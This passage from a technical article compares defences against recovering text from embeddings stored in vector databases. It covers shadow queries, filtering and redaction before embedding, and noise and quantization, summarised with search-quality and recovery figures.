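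### Storing questions instead of documents

Despite its title, *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* does not use cryptography. It aims to keep a database host, or someone who steals the database, from reconstructing documents. The host never gets the documents' own vectors:

1. A language model reads each document and writes questions that the document could help answer.
2. Software groups similar questions together and picks one from each of ten groups, so that they cover different parts of the document.
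3. The embedder turns the ten questions into vectors, which go into the database in random order in place of the document's vector.
4. When a user's query is close to one of the questions, the system looks up which document the question belongs to and returns that document.

For a hospital note about Maria Keller, one question might be "Which patients in their fifties had chest pain?" Inverting the question's embedding would reveal its text but not her name.

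Feng and colleagues tested this on samples from ten collections, with GTR-base as the embedder. They cut each document to 32 tokens, the length at which the released Vec2Text model works best. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the recovered text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages across the ten collections.

| Measure | No defense | Noise at 0.01 | Shadow queries |
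|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality (NDCG@10) | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.415 |
| Recovery by an attacker unaware of the defense (ROUGE-1) | 91.2 | 39.5 | 27.1 |
| Recovery by an attacker who knows the defense (ROUGE-1) | – | – | 33.8 |

The informed attacker knows the defence's method and settings, and tries to combine several questions about the same document. This raised recovery by about seven points, but it stayed far below the 91 for unprotected vectors. Feng and colleagues used an uninformed attacker to compare the defence with noise. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that noise would do much worse against an informed one, but the two studies used different texts and measures.

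Search quality fell slightly on average, but the change varied between collections. Search improved on two and got worse on eight. On ArguAna, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. The owner also has to run a language model on every document and store ten vectors instead of one.

The questions seem easy to recover. When compared with the documents, the questions had an average ROUGE-1 score of about 28, and text recovered from their vectors scored almost the same, at 27. The protection therefore probably comes from how little each question reveals rather than from difficulty in inverting its vector. If the language model writes "Why was Maria Keller admitted?", that question puts the name back in the database. Feng and colleagues did not measure how many names or other sensitive details the questions contained.

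A document's ten questions together contained between 48% and 80% of its words, depending on the collection. Feng and colleagues cite this as evidence that the questions cover the document well, but it also means that an attacker who could correctly group the questions by document would learn much of each document's content. The random order makes grouping harder, unless the attacker has the list that links questions to documents.

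The method does not protect users' searches either. The host still receives each query's vector, and queries are often short enough to invert well.

### Checking the text before embedding it

An embedding can contain only information from the text that went into the embedder. If a filter blocks a text before it is embedded, there is no vector to invert. If software removes a name first, an attacker can only guess it from the remaining words. Knowing about this defence does not help the attacker, whereas it does help against noise and probably against quantization.

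Filtering text before embedding it works well for content that a platform forbids to everyone, such as terrorist propaganda. It adds one more check per text and may block some harmless texts by mistake. Any text that the filter misses still becomes a vector, so it gets no protection. A database host that receives only vectors cannot filter the text and would have to rely on probes.

The same approach fails for content that only some people may see, because the operator must make one decision about each text before knowing who will receive its vector. In the hospital example, embedding the full notes could expose Maria Keller's name to researchers who receive the vectors. But if the hospital removes the name first, a doctor who searches for "Maria Keller" may not find her notes.

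The hospital could instead keep two sets of vectors. Doctors would search vectors of the full notes, and researchers would search vectors of notes without names. This solves the problem only with access controls, and it roughly doubles the computation and storage needed for embeddings. Each additional group with different access rights, such as billing staff who may see names but not diagnoses, would need another set.

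Redaction also leaves in details that the software misses and clues in the rest of the text. A note about "the mayor's husband" identifies someone without naming him, and a probe might infer a patient's sex from a pronoun.

### Which defense suits which leak

The table gives the main result for each defence. "Not measured" means none of the studies above tested it. The recovery scores come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

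| Defense | Leak it addresses | Effect on recovery | Cost to search | Attacker who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise at 0.01 | Someone gets vectors without the text | BLEU falls from 80 to 10 | 2% | Recovers 72% to 78% of the clean BLEU score |
| 8-bit quantization | Someone gets vectors without the text | BLEU falls by 24% to 68% | At most 2% | Not measured |
| Concept-aware noise at ε = 10 | Vectors reveal particular kinds of words | Recovery falls from 60% to 19% (STS12) and from 77% to 32% (FiQA) | 30% on FiQA | Formal guarantee, but recovery not measured |
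| Shadow queries | A host or thief reads the database | ROUGE-1 falls from 91 to 27 | About 4% on average | ROUGE-1 of 34 |
| Access control | Someone without permission asks for vectors | No vector to invert, if the control works | None for permitted users | Must find a way around it; failure rate not measured |
| Searchable encryption | A host or thief reads the database | Vectors unreadable without the key | Slower; not measured | Needs the key; not measured |
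| Private information retrieval | A host learns which record a user fetches | None for stored vectors | Not measured | Not measured |
| Filtering before embedding | Content forbidden to everyone | No vector for blocked texts | Blocked texts missing from search | Can use only what the filter misses; not measured |
| Redaction before embedding | Details forbidden to everyone who gets that set of vectors | Removed details absent | Searches for removed details may fail | Can use only missed details and remaining clues; not measured |
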